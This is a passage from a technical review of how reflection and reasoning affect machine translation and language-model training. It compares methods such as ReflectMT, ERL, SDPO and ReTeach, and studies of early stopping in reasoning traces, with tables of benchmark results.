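The model that trained with thinking and then translated without it was the worst of the four, and the 4-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. This training never rewarded direct translations, so nothing in it taught the model to carry the benefit of thinking over to them. ReflectMT's second stage does reward them, which makes it the essential part of the design, however much the reflections contribute.

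### Better translations to learn from

Reflection could also help by improving the training data. Revising a translation usually improves it, and a model trained on better translations will translate better, even if it never sees a critique. Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025) tested this idea in *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, using Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to translate English into Xhosa. They first trained it to write an explanation leading to each translation, using explanations by a larger model. All six styles of explanation gave slightly worse results than ordinary training on pairs of sentences.

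Explanations that contained draft translations did help, by up to 3.5 BLEU points. Zebaze and colleagues suspected that some of these drafts were better than the translations in the dataset, so they took the best available translation of each sentence, discarded the surrounding text and trained the model to produce it directly. This helped even more, raising BLEU from 14 to 18 and cutting the MetricX error from 8 to 5.6. Drafts of whole sentences had been useful as targets rather than as reasoning. But when the larger model split a sentence into short phrases and translated those, the phrases worked better as intermediate text than as additional training pairs. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not change the ranking of the methods.

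Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, found a similar split in a much bigger model of 111 billion parameters. A translation model drafted a translation of each document, revised it for accuracy and then for fluency, and produced a final version. Fewer than a tenth of the documents improved substantially, and the researchers kept about 28,000 that did. Training on the final versions alone raised the average XCOMET score from 77.3 to 81.5. Adding the drafts and revisions as reasoning, which the model then also writes when it translates, raised the score to 82.0, so nearly nine tenths of the gain was available without any reasoning text.

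Cohere, a company that sells language models, has built this approach into a product. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that translates without reasoning. To make training data, the model drafts a translation, a second model marks the errors and a third corrects them, for up to ten rounds. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to make the corrected version more likely and the flawed draft less likely. This step raised the average score over 14 languages from 76.2% to 80.1%. The trained model doesn't need to write a critique before it translates. An optional mode with extra steps scores slightly higher on the 2026 competition set (84.4 against 83.6), but does slightly worse on terminology and long documents.

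ReflectMT's results fit this explanation fairly well. Supervised training on the final translations alone raised the base model's score from 73.52 to 75.86, which is most of the gain from training on the full format (76.35). The explanation doesn't fully apply to reinforcement learning, which uses no target translations, but with GRPO the model also learns from its own better translations without requiring a critique.

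### Whether reasoning helps translation at all

If writing out reasoning doesn't improve a translation, there is little to internalise, and a reasoning model is a baseline that uses more compute than it needs. Much of the evidence up to early 2026 suggested that reasoning doesn't help. Zebaze and colleagues ran six sizes of Qwen3 from English into ten languages with thinking on and off. The difference was usually under half a point of MetricX, slightly favouring no thinking. Rajaee and colleagues tested four larger models on nine language pairs, and all four averaged better without reasoning. When translating into Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.3 without reasoning and 70.4 with it. Li and colleagues report DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B only with reasoning switched on. Switching it off might have given them baselines that were just as good and used less compute.

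Rajaee and colleagues think the problem is how these models reason, working through a text piece by piece and rarely reconsidering. Training that rewards only the translation doesn't fix this. The model in *DeepTrans* (2025) soon stopped producing any reasoning under such a reward, and when the developers required at least ten tokens of it, the model filled them with empty phrases. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes the same kind of boilerplate and reports an improvement once the developers also rewarded the reasoning.

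Reflecting on a finished draft may be more useful than thinking beforehand. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (Li, Ji and Tiedemann, 2025) varied how many tokens models could use for thinking. For direct translation, scores rose a little with the first hundred tokens and then stayed flat up to 2,000. But when Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters corrected their own drafts without thinking, the corrected versions were often no better than the drafts or were worse. With 500 or 1,000 tokens of thinking, they were consistently better. This supports ReflectMT's choice to put the reasoning after the draft.

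More recent results show more benefit from reasoning in general. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) covered 54 target languages and gave the models the whole document as context. Thinking cut the MetricX error of Qwen3-32B from 6.65 to 6.25 and that of Gemma 4 31B from 3.58 to 3.32. Two of these researchers had found no benefit the year before. When models in the 2026 study repeatedly revised their own translations, the wording generally became less literal each time, which is the kind of change that translating an idiom requires. For Gemma 4 31B, the second version had less error than the first (3.35 against 3.50), but the third had about as much as the first (3.49), although the model didn't write a third version of every sentence.

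In *M-GATE* (2026), which covers 27 reasoning settings, switching reasoning on improved translation for the large majority of models. The biggest gains are in *Hy-MT3*. Its authors scored each translation with their own method, TransRubric, which relies on two language models, and with GEMBA, which here relies on a third. These are averages over four groups of tests:

| Model | TransRubric, thinking off and on | GEMBA, thinking off and on |
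|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.27, 94.09 | 78.98, 82.68 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 86.01, 92.13 | 81.47, 82.77 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.02, 91.45 | 81.08, 82.56 |

The gains are much smaller on GEMBA. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which gains most, is also one of the two TransRubric judges, so it partly judged its own translations. It improves most between Mandarin and minority languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, by 21 points on TransRubric and 6 on GEMBA. Between English and a set of better-resourced languages, it gains 2.5 and 1.2 points respectively. Thinking therefore seems to help most with the languages a model is weakest in. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have hardly tested ReflectMT on such languages. Rewards from a judge may also work less well there. Kocmi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their model worse in a few low-resource languages, which they attributed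 to the judge's weakness in those languages.

Direct translation has also improved. Hy-MT3-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion parameters for each token and does no thinking, averaged 88.50 on TransRubric and 81.87 on GEMBA, compared with 92.08 and 82.96 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with thinking. Teams that don't need to limit computation still refine their translations explicitly. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), a competition entry, a model produced a series of refinements for each passage and language models voted on the best.

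### How many sentences repay the training

Reinforcement learning for ReflectMT took about 770 GPU hours, expressed in Nvidia A100s with 40 GB of memory, and the supervised stage took about three more. Compared with Qwen3-8B with reflection, the trained model saves 786.63 − 47.57 ≈ 739 tokens per sentence on WMT24. If one GPU generates v tokens per second, the number of sentences N after which the saving equals the 770 hours is

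N = 770 × 3,600 × v / 739 ≈ 3,750 v

At an assumed 1,000 tokens per second, the break-even point is about 3.75 million sentences. Jungo and An's 9-billion-parameter model wrote 20.67 million tokens for $1.03 at $0.79 an hour, which implies a faster rate of roughly 4,400 tokens per second. At that speed the break-even point rises to about 16.5 million sentences, because each saved token is worth less when generation is faster. A service that translates 100,000 sentences a day would break even in 38 days at the slower speed and 165 at the faster one. At $0.79 an hour, the training would cost about $610, and the faster speed would save about $37 per million sentences.

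These figures assume that both models run equally fast on the type of GPU used for training. They leave out the time spent reading prompts and the compute used to generate the training examples with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Li and colleagues don't say whether the 770 hours include running DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. If the hours don't include that, the true break-even point could be much higher.

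The break-even point also depends on which model ReflectMT is compared with. Qwen2.5-14B with reflection writes only 209 tokens per sentence. If each of them costs twice as much as one of ReflectMT's, the break-even point doubles to about 33 million sentences at the faster speed. Compared with a model that already translates directly, ReflectMT saves no tokens, so only better translations could justify its training. Direct training may also be cheaper. The main models in *MT-R1-Zero* trained for about 13 hours on four Nvidia H800s, or 52 GPU hours, using automatic metrics instead of a large judge. H800s are faster than A100s, but that would explain only part of the difference.

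Direct translation is also faster, regardless of how many sentences are translated. If two models generate tokens at the same rate, a user waits about a sixteenth as long for 48 tokens as for 787.

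## Experiments that train a model to reproduce its corrected second attempt

The second stage of ReflectMT rewards better first drafts, but the model has to come up with those drafts itself. A more direct approach is to let a model improve its answer and then train it to give the improved answer straight away.

### Turning multi-step procedures into direct answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried this at Meta with supervised training. They borrowed their terms from psychology. System 1 is a model that answers directly, and System 2 is any method that writes intermediate text first. They ran several System 2 procedures on Llama-2-70B-chat, kept the final answers, threw away the intermediate text and trained the same model to go straight from the question to the answer. They had no answer key, so they filtered for consistency instead, for example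 by taking a majority vote over repeated samples. These are the results, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

| Procedure | Task | Direct answer | With the procedure | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Join the last letters of some words | 30.0% (27) | 44.5% (42) | 98.0% (26) |
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Track a series of coin flips | 56.1% (62) | 77.2% (112) | 75.7% (50) |
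| Remove bias from the question, then answer | Trivia questions containing a biased opinion | 51.6% (165) | 76.0% (147) | 81.3% (56) |
| Score by several criteria, then combine | Choose the better of two chatbot replies | 32.0% (4) | 49.1% (2,118) | 58.4% (4) |
| Chain of thought | GSM8K maths problems | 7.6% (57) | 52.8% (270) | 7.1% (18) |

In three of the five cases, the trained model beat the procedure that had supplied its training answers, partly because the consistency filter removes many of the procedure's mistakes. Without the filter, accuracy on the last-letter task was 87.5%. Training on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way, gave 69.5%, so more than half of the improvement on that task didn't require rephrasing. On coin flips, the same control scored 54.5%, no better than the untrained model, so the rephrasing mattered there. But the trained model's coin-flip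 answers still averaged 50 tokens, which is long for a yes or no, and may include some reasoning steps.

The clearest success is the model trained to judge chatbot replies. The original procedure lists criteria, scores both replies on each one and averages the scores. The trained model writes only its verdict, in four tokens, and agrees with human raters more often than the procedure does. It is also less affected by the order of the replies. Swapping them changed its verdict in 12.2% of cases, compared with 30.4% for the full procedure. On MT-bench, a set of conversations from outside its training data, it agreed with human experts 72.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the procedure.

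Training a model to answer without chain of thought failed on the maths problems in GSM8K. Yu and colleagues trained on 7,461 questions, each paired with the majority answer from ten written solutions. The trained model did no better than the original model prompted with eight questions and their answers, without working. Yu and colleagues say that maths problems need a very different kind of reasoning from the other tasks, but they did not test this or any other explanation. About 43% of the training answers were wrong, which probably contributed to the failure.

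The more likely cause is that GSM8K requires computation, usually several calculations in a row, while rephrasing a question or ignoring a biased opinion mostly requires reading the question properly. Snell and colleagues got a small model to add numbers without a scratch pad, but every problem in their training set followed the same procedure, whereas the steps in GSM8K change from one problem to the next.

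Later methods check attempts with a program or an environment instead of by agreement among samples. They also repeat the cycle throughout training, so that the model corrects its current mistakes and not just those it made at the start. Most are no longer designed to remove the reasoning that comes before an answer.

### Attempt, feedback, reflection, second attempt

Shi and colleagues, at the University of Southern California and Microsoft, published Experiential Reinforcement Learning (ERL) in February 2026. The model makes a first attempt at a task, and the environment returns a reward and brief feedback, such as a message that the agent fell into a hole. If the reward is below the maximum of 1, the model writes a reflection on what to do differently. The prompt for this reflection contains the task, the attempt, the feedback, the reward and a memory of reflections that worked on earlier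 tasks.

The model then makes a second attempt, y₂, which earns a reward r₂. The prompt for this attempt contains the task and the reflection but not the first attempt. GRPO trains the model on both attempts and on the reflection. The reflection also receives r₂ as its reward, because a good reflection is one that leads to success.

The last step is internalisation. It uses the loss

L_distill(θ) = −E[ 1(r₂ > 0) · log π_θ(y₂ | x) ]

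Here π_θ(y₂ | x) is the probability that the model, with weights θ, would produce the second attempt from the task alone. 1(r₂ > 0) equals 1 if the second attempt earned any reward and 0 if it earned none, and E is the average over training examples. Reducing this loss makes successful second attempts more likely without the reflection in the prompt. The probabilities that change most are those of tokens the model would have been unlikely to write without the reflection.

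When a task is scored only as solved or failed, the condition r₂ > 0 keeps only the successful second attempts. If a task gives partial credit, a second attempt with a reward of 0.3 counts as much as a perfect one, and the model can learn to imitate a second attempt that was worse than its first.

Shi and colleagues originally had the model reflect on every attempt, including successful ones, but training became unstable. Some reflections on successful attempts contained shortcuts that worked only for that task. Early in training, when first attempts earned little reward, the reflections and second attempts also dominated the updates, although the model would have neither when deployed. Having the model reflect only on failed attempts reduced both problems.

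The published algorithm stores a reflection in memory only if the reward r₂ is greater than 1, the threshold that triggers reflection. No reward is greater than 1, so the algorithm as written would never store a reflection. The experiments must have used a slightly different rule.

### Puzzles with hidden rules

Shi and colleagues tested ERL on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with three tasks. In FrozenLake, the model crosses a grid without stepping into a hole. In Sokoban, it pushes a box onto a target. The researchers replaced the usual symbols in both games with letters and left out the rules, so the model had to discover what each letter meant. It earned a reward only for finishing a puzzle. In HotpotQA, the model answered questions that require facts from several documents and could search Wikipedia over up to five turns.

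The baseline was GRPO on the same rewards, with ten attempts per task. To keep the computation roughly equal, ERL made half as many first attempts and half as many second attempts, or four of each according to the paper's appendix. The final scores are average rewards between 0 and 1:

| Model and task | GRPO | ERL | ERL without memory | ERL without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
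| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

ERL beat GRPO in all six comparisons, and by a very large margin for Qwen on Sokoban. GRPO had little to learn from there, because it learns nothing from a puzzle when every attempt in the group fails. ERL's feedback and reflections can still provide information when that happens. Every puzzle has the same hidden rules, so a lesson from one, such as which letter represents the box, applies to all the others.

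This is knowledge, which training transfers easily. The jump from 0.06 to 0.87 on Sokoban probably owes more to learning the rules than to learning to plan without help. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain partly to Sokoban's need for long-term planning, but their puzzles had a single box and a solution of at most eight moves. A GRPO baseline with the rules in its prompt would separate the two effects. On HotpotQA, which has fewer unknown rules and gives partial rewards for partial answers, ERL gained 0.11 and 0.03.

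In the version without reflection, the model still made a second attempt, but its prompt contained the full record of the first attempt and a general instruction to do better. For Qwen on Sokoban, this produced about two thirds of the improvement over GRPO. But on FrozenLake, the same version did much worse than GRPO (0.60 against 0.86), so a second attempt without a diagnosis can make results worse.

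Memory made a clear difference only for Qwen on FrozenLake. For Olmo on Sokoban, ERL did better without it. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model that reflects poorly may store inaccurate lessons early and then keep using them. That is plausible, but with only 100 test puzzles, a score of 0.20 has a standard error of up to about 0.04, which is the size of the difference.

Shi and colleagues did not test ERL without its internalisation step, so it is unclear how much that step improves first attempts. GRPO also trains first attempts directly, and what the model learns from reflecting and trying again changes the same weights. Second attempts stayed ahead of first attempts throughout training, so the model never absorbed everything that reflection provided. Some gap is inevitable because a second attempt benefits from feedback on the same puzzle.

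### Rewarding only the reflection

First attempts can improve even when the model isn't trained to reproduce its corrections. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Writer used the same cycle, in which the model fails a task, reflects and tries again. When the second attempt succeeded, they used GRPO to reward only the tokens of the reflection, setting the advantage of all other tokens, including those in the answers, to zero.

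They trained four small models to call software functions and six to solve Countdown problems, which ask for an equation that reaches a target from three or four given numbers. Examples from both tasks show the pattern:

| Model and task | First attempt, before and after training | Second attempt, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B, function calls | 32.6%, 48.6% | 34.8%, 52.9% |
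| Qwen2 7B, function calls | 66.4%, 72.2% | 69.4%, 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, function calls | 64.9%, 68.7% | 70.9%, 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 6.0%, 34.9% | 10.2%, 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 31.7%, 41.6% | 38.0%, 50.3% |

First attempts improved for all ten models, by an average of 7.8 points on function calls and 12.3 on Countdown. For nine of the ten, the first attempt after training was better than the second attempt before training.

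Bensal and colleagues' other results don't support their suggestion that learning to reflect made the models better at reasoning in general. On GSM8K and MATH, two standard sets of maths problems, most scores changed by no more than a point, and Qwen2.5 7B lost about two points on each. The errors of Qwen2 1.5B on function calls suggest that it learned something narrower, about the task itself. After training, it chose the wrong function in 21.3% of cases, down from 33.9%, and its formatting errors fell from 8.2% to 4.8%, but it got the parameters wrong exactly as often as before, in 25.3% of cases. Bensal and colleagues also report no baseline trained on rewards for correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding reflections teaches this better than rewarding answers does.

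The training also did not make reflection redundant. The average gain from a second attempt grew from 3.5 to 4.7 points on function calls and from 4.8 to 8.6 points on Countdown. Some of that gain comes from the retry itself, since only failed attempts are retried. Even so, a user would lose more accuracy by skipping reflection after this training than before it.

These results make ERL harder to interpret, because ERL rewards reflections too. Some of the improvement in its first attempts may come from those rewards rather than from imitating the second attempts.

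### SDPO re-scores the first attempt

A model can also learn from feedback without making a second attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. The model first answers a question as the student. A copy of the model, the teacher, then gets the question together with feedback on the answer. The teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible token at each position in the student's answer, without writing an answer of its own.

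One example asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The student's code includes n, and the feedback is that it shouldn't. The teacher, which is the model with that feedback in its prompt, gives a much lower probability than the student to the part of the code that adds 1 to n, and a similar probability to most of the rest. It locates the mistake without being shown a correct solution.

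The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities. If x is the question, f the feedback and y_<t the part of the student's answer before position t, the loss is

L_SDPO(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad[ π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t) ] )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The stopgrad operator prevents training from changing the teacher's side of the comparison. Without it, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

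Hübotter and colleagues show that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which each candidate token has its own advantage:

A = log( teacher's probability / student's probability )

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.2. The advantage is log(0.25) ≈ −1.4, so training makes the token less likely. An alternative token that the student gives 0.1 and the teacher gives 0.7 has an advantage of log(7) ≈ +1.9. GRPO would have given every token in the function the same advantage, including the correct ones.

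The feedback can be an error message, a failed test or a correct answer that the student gave in another attempt at the same question. This last option lets SDPO work even where the environment only marks answers right or wrong. Scoring an existing answer takes much less time than generating a new one, so SDPO adds little to training time. It needs a teacher that changes slowly. When Hübotter and colleagues updated the teacher fully at every step, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. With two kinds of slowly changing teacher, accuracy peaked at 49.3% and 50.6%.

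### What SDPO gained

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, Qwen3-8B started at 27.9%. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Both methods trained on the same problems used in the final test, with half of the unit tests available during training. The comparison between them is therefore fair, but the scores are weak evidence of how well either model would do on new problems.

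The science and tool-use experiments used separate test questions. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% across five subjects and two models, and SDPO scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons. About two thirds of its overall lead comes from chemistry with Olmo, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. In biology, SDPO scored about three points lower than GRPO with both models.

SDPO depends on how well the model can use feedback in its prompt. Its advantage over GRPO grew with the size of the Qwen3 model, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5 1.5B. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can fail in mathematics even with a stronger model.

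Hübotter and colleagues also trained a model on one hard problem at a time, starting before the model had ever solved it. On nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solves, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the prompt over a long conversation. Before training, a model with one round of feedback in its prompt solved most of these problems less than 1% of the time, so repeated training on feedback helped even when a single round was too weak to produce a correct answer.

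### Learning from the student's own text

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with a method much closer to ERL's internalisation step. They had the teacher write new answers with the feedback in its prompt, then trained the student to imitate the successful ones. Imitation reached 42.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 48.8% for SDPO, and required twice as many generated answers. It also did slightly more damage to the model's other abilities. Average accuracy on four unrelated tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.4% with imitation.

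The usual explanation is that a student trained by imitation learns from text it would not have written. In training it always continues from the teacher's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own. Once it makes a mistake that the teacher would have avoided, it has not been trained to continue from there. SDPO trains the student on those situations, because the teacher evaluates text that the student produced.

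The imitation experiment used answers from the initial teacher, while SDPO's teacher normally improves along with the student. That doesn't explain the difference in results, because SDPO still reached 48.8% when its teacher stayed frozen at its initial weights. The imitator also learned only from successful answers and copied the chosen tokens instead of matching all the probabilities, and either of these differences could have contributed.

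ERL's loss has the same weakness, because it trains the model on second attempts that the model wrote with a reflection in its prompt. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such data can make training unstable, and they limit how much each update can change the model. They also describe a version of their loss that would work like SDPO, where the student writes the text and the teacher has the reflection in its prompt.

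### What the teacher has in its prompt

How much the teacher can add depends on its prompt. In one set of SDPO runs, students reached 39.9% when the teacher saw only the output of the failed program, 42.6% when it saw a correct solution from another attempt, and 48.3% when it saw both. Adding the student's failed attempt to the prompt lowered the result to 44.5%. When the teacher wrote its own answers, 30.0% of them produced the same output as the student's attempt if that attempt was in the prompt, compared with 10.1% if it was not. Seeing the failed attempt seems to have made the teacher more likely to repeat the mistake.

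*ReTeach* (Tang, Li and Yu, 2026) nevertheless builds the teacher's prompt from failed attempts. When the student gets a question wrong, the teacher writes a reflection and tries again. If it fails, it reflects on all the attempts so far and retries, with a limit of two rounds. The prompt used for distillation contains the failed attempts and the last reflection, but no successful retry or reference answer. The teacher then re-scores the student's original answer, as in SDPO. Tang and colleagues use a successful retry only as a sign that the reflection was useful, so they can give less weight to questions the teacher never solved, or leave them out.

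They trained Qwen3-8B with this method and several others and averaged the results over six tests of maths, science and tool use:

| Method | What the teacher has besides the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | no teacher | 61.9% |
| GRPO | no teacher | 64.1% |
| RLSD | the correct answer | 63.9% |
| CEPO | correct and incorrect answers, for two contrasting teachers | 64.2% |
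| RESD | a reflection on the failure, a stored list of lessons, earlier successful attempts and feedback based on the correct answer | 62.7% |
| ReTeach | failed attempts and the last reflection | 65.5% |

RESD, the other method here that uses reflection, gives its teacher the most information and gained the least. OPSD, which gives the teacher a complete worked solution, could be run only on the three maths tests, where it averaged 63.8%, compared with 64.3% for GRPO and 65.6% for ReTeach. Giving the teacher the answer may not help much when the student has to find it itself.

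Tang and colleagues describe two more reflection-based methods without testing them. HERO gives its teacher hints for each turn of a task, based on the completed interaction and what the environment returned. ROSD uses reflection to find where an attempt went wrong and distills only from that point on.

ReTeach leads GRPO by only 1.4 points, and the two differ by 0.1 points on AIME 2025, a maths competition. Removing the reflections but keeping the retries lowered ReTeach's physics score from 64.2% to 62.9%. The untrained model scored 59.8%, so 3.1 of the 4.4 points gained in physics did not depend on written reflection. A second round of reflection added 0.7 points, and a third added only 0.1.

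Tang and colleagues took their science and tool-use tests from Hübotter and colleagues but did not compare ReTeach with SDPO. Hübotter and colleagues reported much higher scores. In physics, their Qwen3-8B runs reached 72.7% with GRPO and 75.6% with SDPO, while Tang and colleagues' GRPO run started from almost the same accuracy and reached only 62.0%. Tang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and Hübotter and colleagues reported the best score from any point in a run, both of which would widen the gap. But since GRPO can do so much better on this test, ReTeach's advantage over a weak GRPO run may not carry over to a strong one.

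### Reasoning before the answer usually stays

Removing the reflection on a failed attempt is a much smaller change than removing the reasoning before an answer. Apart from the 2024 experiments, these methods remove only the first:

| Method | What the model no longer needs in use | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 distillation | rephrasing, rewriting, separate scores or chain of thought | removed, though some answers are long enough to include working |
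| ERL | feedback on a failed attempt and the reflection on it | allowed |
| Rewarding only the reflection | the reflection on a failed attempt | requested for Countdown, not for function calls |
| SDPO | feedback and earlier solutions | kept, but shorter |
| ReTeach | failed attempts and the reflections on them | kept |

ERL's models could write up to 8,196 tokens per response, and in HotpotQA they could reason between searches. Any reasoning in a successful second attempt is part of y₂, so the internalisation loss trains the model to write out that reasoning. Tang and colleagues say their student answers in a single pass, meaning one response without retries. The student scored 78.6% on AIME 2024, which a model of its size almost certainly couldn't do without reasoning at length.

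The function-calling experiment comes closest to testing direct answers, because its prompts ask for a function call without mentioning reasoning, both before and after training. It therefore shows that direct answers improved, not that they replaced reasoning. System 2 distillation is the only method here meant to replace chain of thought, and it failed on maths problems.

SDPO reduces reasoning without eliminating it. On the science and tool-use tasks, its responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and in chemistry with Olmo they were one-eleventh as long. Hübotter and colleagues give an example in which the model has to choose which of four values correctly describes how a molecule divides between octanol and water. The GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including the word "Wait" 25 times and a remark that it was going in circles, and chose the wrong value. The SDPO model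 wrote 764 tokens and chose the right one. It used the molecule's general polarity to estimate that the value should lie between 2.0 and 3.0, and picked the only option in that range. This reasoning is easy to follow but contains no calculation to check.

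## Where a reasoning trace settles its answer, and training that stops there

SDPO shortened reasoning as a side effect of learning from feedback. Other methods shorten it deliberately, by stopping once the answer appears settled. Whether that is safe depends on what a model does after it first reaches an answer, which researchers have studied by analyzing thousands of reasoning traces.

### How often reflection changes the answer

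Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. Another language model read each trace and listed every line that gave an answer or was one trivial step short of giving one. A program then marked each candidate answer right or wrong. People checked 426 of the candidates and accepted 94%.

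Kang and colleagues treat everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and generally fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one.

These percentages make reflection look less useful than it is, because the method counts every restatement of an answer as a new candidate. If a model writes "so the answer is 38" twice in a row, the repetition counts as a confirming reflection, although the model has checked nothing. Comparing the first answer with the final one avoids this problem. These are averages over the five sets for five of the models:

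| Model | First answer | Final answer | Tokens up to the first answer | Tokens of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |

Reflection added about 1.5 to 3.5 points across all eight models. Kang and colleagues report that it took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, but the token counts in their breakdown give a share of about 15% to 41%.

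Most of the models gave more candidate answers on easy problems than on hard ones. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.9 per trace on MATH500, a set of 500 school competition problems, and 3.7 on the much harder AIME 2025. Reflection took up 48% of its reasoning on MATH500 and 23% on AIME 2025, so there is a smaller share to cut on the harder problems, where the reasoning is longest.

Rare corrections can still improve accuracy substantially. On MATH500, 92.2% of Qwen3-8B's first answers and 97.4% of its final answers were right, so reflection removed two thirds of the errors. With about six reflections per trace, that net gain of 5.2 percentage points requires only about one correction per hundred reflections.

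### Reflection in training data improves the first answer

Models trained on long, reflective traces do well, even though reflection rarely changes an answer. To investigate why, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on traces with different amounts of reflection. They took traces that stated the right answer more than six times and made six versions of the dataset. The first version cut each trace at its first candidate answer, the second at its second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written the traces then ended the reasoning in each shortened trace and gave a final answer. Every version had 28 million tokens, so the version with the shortest traces covered 6,754 problems and the version with the longest covered 3,405.

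Training on traces with more reflection gave better results, even with half as many problems. With traces from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the longest version scored an average of 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from first answers and 1.15 from corrections.

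Reinforcement learning also seems to improve mainly the first answer. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

This supports the idea behind ReflectMT, that a model can learn from reflection and then do without it. The models trained on the longest traces wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection than those trained on the shortest, but took about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer. Stopping them at that answer should keep most of the gain and save all of the extra tokens, although Kang and colleagues tried their stopping rule only on Qwen3-8B. Thousands of tokens of reasoning still come before the first answer, so it is not a direct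 answer.

It is less clear why the reflection helps. Kang and colleagues suggest that it shows the model several ways of solving the same problem. The corrections themselves don't seem to help. In another experiment, the team varied the share of training traces with a correction between 0% and 100%. Accuracy showed no trend, and the models became no better at correcting wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues' supervised training had also failed to teach correction.

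### Why a settled answer is hard to recognise

A model may settle on an answer before writing it down. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) tested for this by cutting each reasoning trace after every sentence, inserting the marker that ends the reasoning, and having the model answer immediately. They defined the point of convergence as the first cut after which the answer never changes.

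A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces most often converged near the very start on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Its most common convergence point was about 80% of the way through on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 90% on AIME 2024 and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Liu and Wang summarise their maths results as convergence after 60% of the steps, which is earlier than these peaks. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found more waste, with 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens in five models coming after the model had reached its final answer.

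Liu and Wang tried stopping the reasoning once cutting it off at ten consecutive points gave the same answer. On Natural Questions, this saved 36.7% of the tokens and raised accuracy from 35.0% to 38.4%. Stopping early can prevent mistakes like the one in a full trace where the model considered Moira Kelly, the right actress for the voice of Nala in *The Lion King*, then rejected her and moved on to Julie Kavner.

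On harder problems, the same rule cut accuracy from 91% to 55% on MATH-500 and from 73.3% to 13.3% on AIME 2024. When Min and colleagues ran the method on a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 83.3% to zero. The point of convergence can be identified only once the trace is complete, because a model that is still setting up the problem can give the same wrong guess ten times in a row.

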